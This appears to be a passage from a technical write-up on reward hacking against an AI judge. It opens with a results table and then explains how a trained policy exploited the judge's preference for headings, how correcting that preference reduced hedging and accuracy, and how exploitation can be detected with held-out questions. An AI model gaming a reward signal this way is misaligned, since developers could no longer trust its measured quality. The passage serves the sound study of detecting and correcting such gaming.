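| Answers with headings | 20% | 29% | 30% | 54% | 31% |
| Answers with a hedge | 25% | 22% | 22% | 21% | 8% |
| Correct answers to hidden questions | 60% | 63% | 63% | 62% | 57% |
| Accuracy of verdicts with over 90% confidence | 94% | 92% | 92% | 83% | 85% |

The policy learned to use headings because of the judge's weights, since shuffling those weights removed most of the increase in headings. Correcting the judge to stop rewarding headings also removed the increase, so a developer who only counted headings would call the correction a success. But hedges became rare and accuracy fell below its starting level. In this example, the starting policy's longer answers tended to contain both headings and hedges, so rewarding headings had also encouraged hedging. That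 had offset the judge's preference for answers without hedges until the correction.

The developer can also look for signs of exploitation without knowing the cue, by measuring the accuracy of confident verdicts. With 400 such verdicts per policy, the difference between 92% and 85% has a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin accounts for chance in the sample of verdicts but not for differences between training runs, so the developer should train several policies with each kind of weight.

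The developer could next correct for hedging as well, or remove only part of the effect of headings. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several correction strengths. If a weaker correction improves true quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the cue probably carried useful information about quality. They also recommend repeating the test with a starting model from a different family, because the features of its answers may be correlated differently. Each new version of the correction needs new hidden questions, or the developer may choose one that happens to suit the old questions.
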